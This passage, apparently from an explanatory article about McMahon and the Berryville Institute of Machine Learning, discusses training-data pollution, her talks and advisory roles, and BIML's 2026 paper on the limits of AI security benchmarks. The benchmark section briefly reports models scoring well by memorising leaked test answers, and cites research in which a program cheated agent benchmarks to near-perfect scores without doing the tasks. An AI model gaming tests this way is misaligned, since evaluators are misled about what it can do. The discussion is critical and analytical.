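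BIML had already described this idea in its 2020 report as "looping", a risk in which a model's output returns as its own input. The report repeats a rumour that Google's translation system had once learned from web pages it had translated itself. It lists looping eighth among the raw data risks and leaves it out of the top ten. Chatbots made the risk far more important because millions of people could now publish a model's output. In its 2024 report, BIML warns that machine learning systems "should not eat their own output", a line that Duo quotes.

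McGraw thought the damage had already begun. He told Farrow that any collection of internet text made after 2021 was suspect, citing a paper by the researcher Ilia Shumailov. Models have become much more capable since then, even as the internet has filled with machine-written text, so pollution has not caused the general decline one might expect from his comparison with feedback.

It could still do harm on obscure subjects, where a few wrong pages make up a large share of what is available. Model makers also reveal little about how they select their data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much careful filtering has helped. BIML's case for disclosure therefore doesn't depend on its most pessimistic forecast.

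### McMahon's talks and advisory posts

McMahon's recorded comments on these risks are brief. Her profile page at the speakers' agency advertises a talk on making sense of AI in 2024, including "what lies beneath the LLM ocean (spoiler alert: it's polluted)". The phrase combines two of the BIML report's themes, the ocean of training data and its pollution. The agency says the talk can be adjusted to the audience's technical level, and that McMahon's membership of BIML reflects a concern for safe, secure and ethical AI.

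That is a more cautious theme than the one she presented in 2019 at ConverCon, a conference on conversational technology. Its co-founder, Paul Sweeney, recalled in a testimonial for the agency that she began with music recommendation systems and then imagined a vast network of AIs "working in harmony" across everyday life. An organiser's recollection and a title are weak evidence that she changed her mind. She could easily have held both views, since someone who expects AI to be everywhere has more reason to care what it learned from.

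The 2024 report is still the most detailed statement on AI risk that carries her name. By signing it, she endorsed regulating foundation models, a striking position for someone who had spent two decades launching technology products. McGraw called it an odd position for him to take.

The agency's page describes her current work as advising young companies on finding a market for their products. It lists six posts:

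- Neosensory
- Native Voice
- NatureQuant, which measures people's exposure to nature
- Valence Vibrations, which develops software to detect emotion in speech
- Wia
- Brainbaby

Only the Neosensory post has a firm starting date, August 2021. The page is undated, but its sample talk looks ahead "through 2024", so its list of current roles probably describes that period. The list is poor evidence that she still held all six roles in late 2026. BIML's release adds augmented reality to the fields in which she is said to hold patents, again without identifying any patents.

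### "No Security Meter for AI"

BIML returned to the problem of comparing models in May 2026, when it announced the paper *No Security Meter for AI*. The paper argues that buyers cannot rely on a test score to determine whether an AI system is secure. Makers usually compare models with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can get into the training data, and a model may then score well because it has memorized them. Benchmarks also tend to measure narrow skills. A model that is good at finding flaws in other programs may itself be easy to trick. Security also depends on the whole system around the model, including what it can read and which actions it may take. The paper compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on one common type of bug and on trying to break into finished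 programs. Software companies later learned to examine their code and designs, and then to assess how they built software. BIML recommends a similar path for AI, starting with cleaner training data.

Other researchers have found serious faults in benchmarks. BIML's announcement cites work at the University of California, Berkeley, showing that a program could cheat on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents and get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop that April, identifies three basic kinds of weakness in the benchmarks for security agents. The paper is more hopeful than BIML about repairing them, and proposes countermeasures as well as tests that change as new threats appear.

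BIML's alternative also has a limitation. The announcement cites the Building Security In Maturity Model, a survey of companies' software security practices that McGraw helped create, as an example of how the older field progressed. The survey can show that a company follows good practices, but a company can follow them all and still release an insecure product. BIML acknowledges that even good processes won't provide a security meter.

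The paper appeared while companies were still looking for basic guidance. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that they faced overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations, with little agreement on where to begin. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the paper a week after BIML announced it, calling it a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

It is unknown whether McMahon helped write it. Neither BIML's announcement nor Schneier's post names the authors. Purdue University's notice for a November talk on the subject, *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), names only McGraw, as the speaker.
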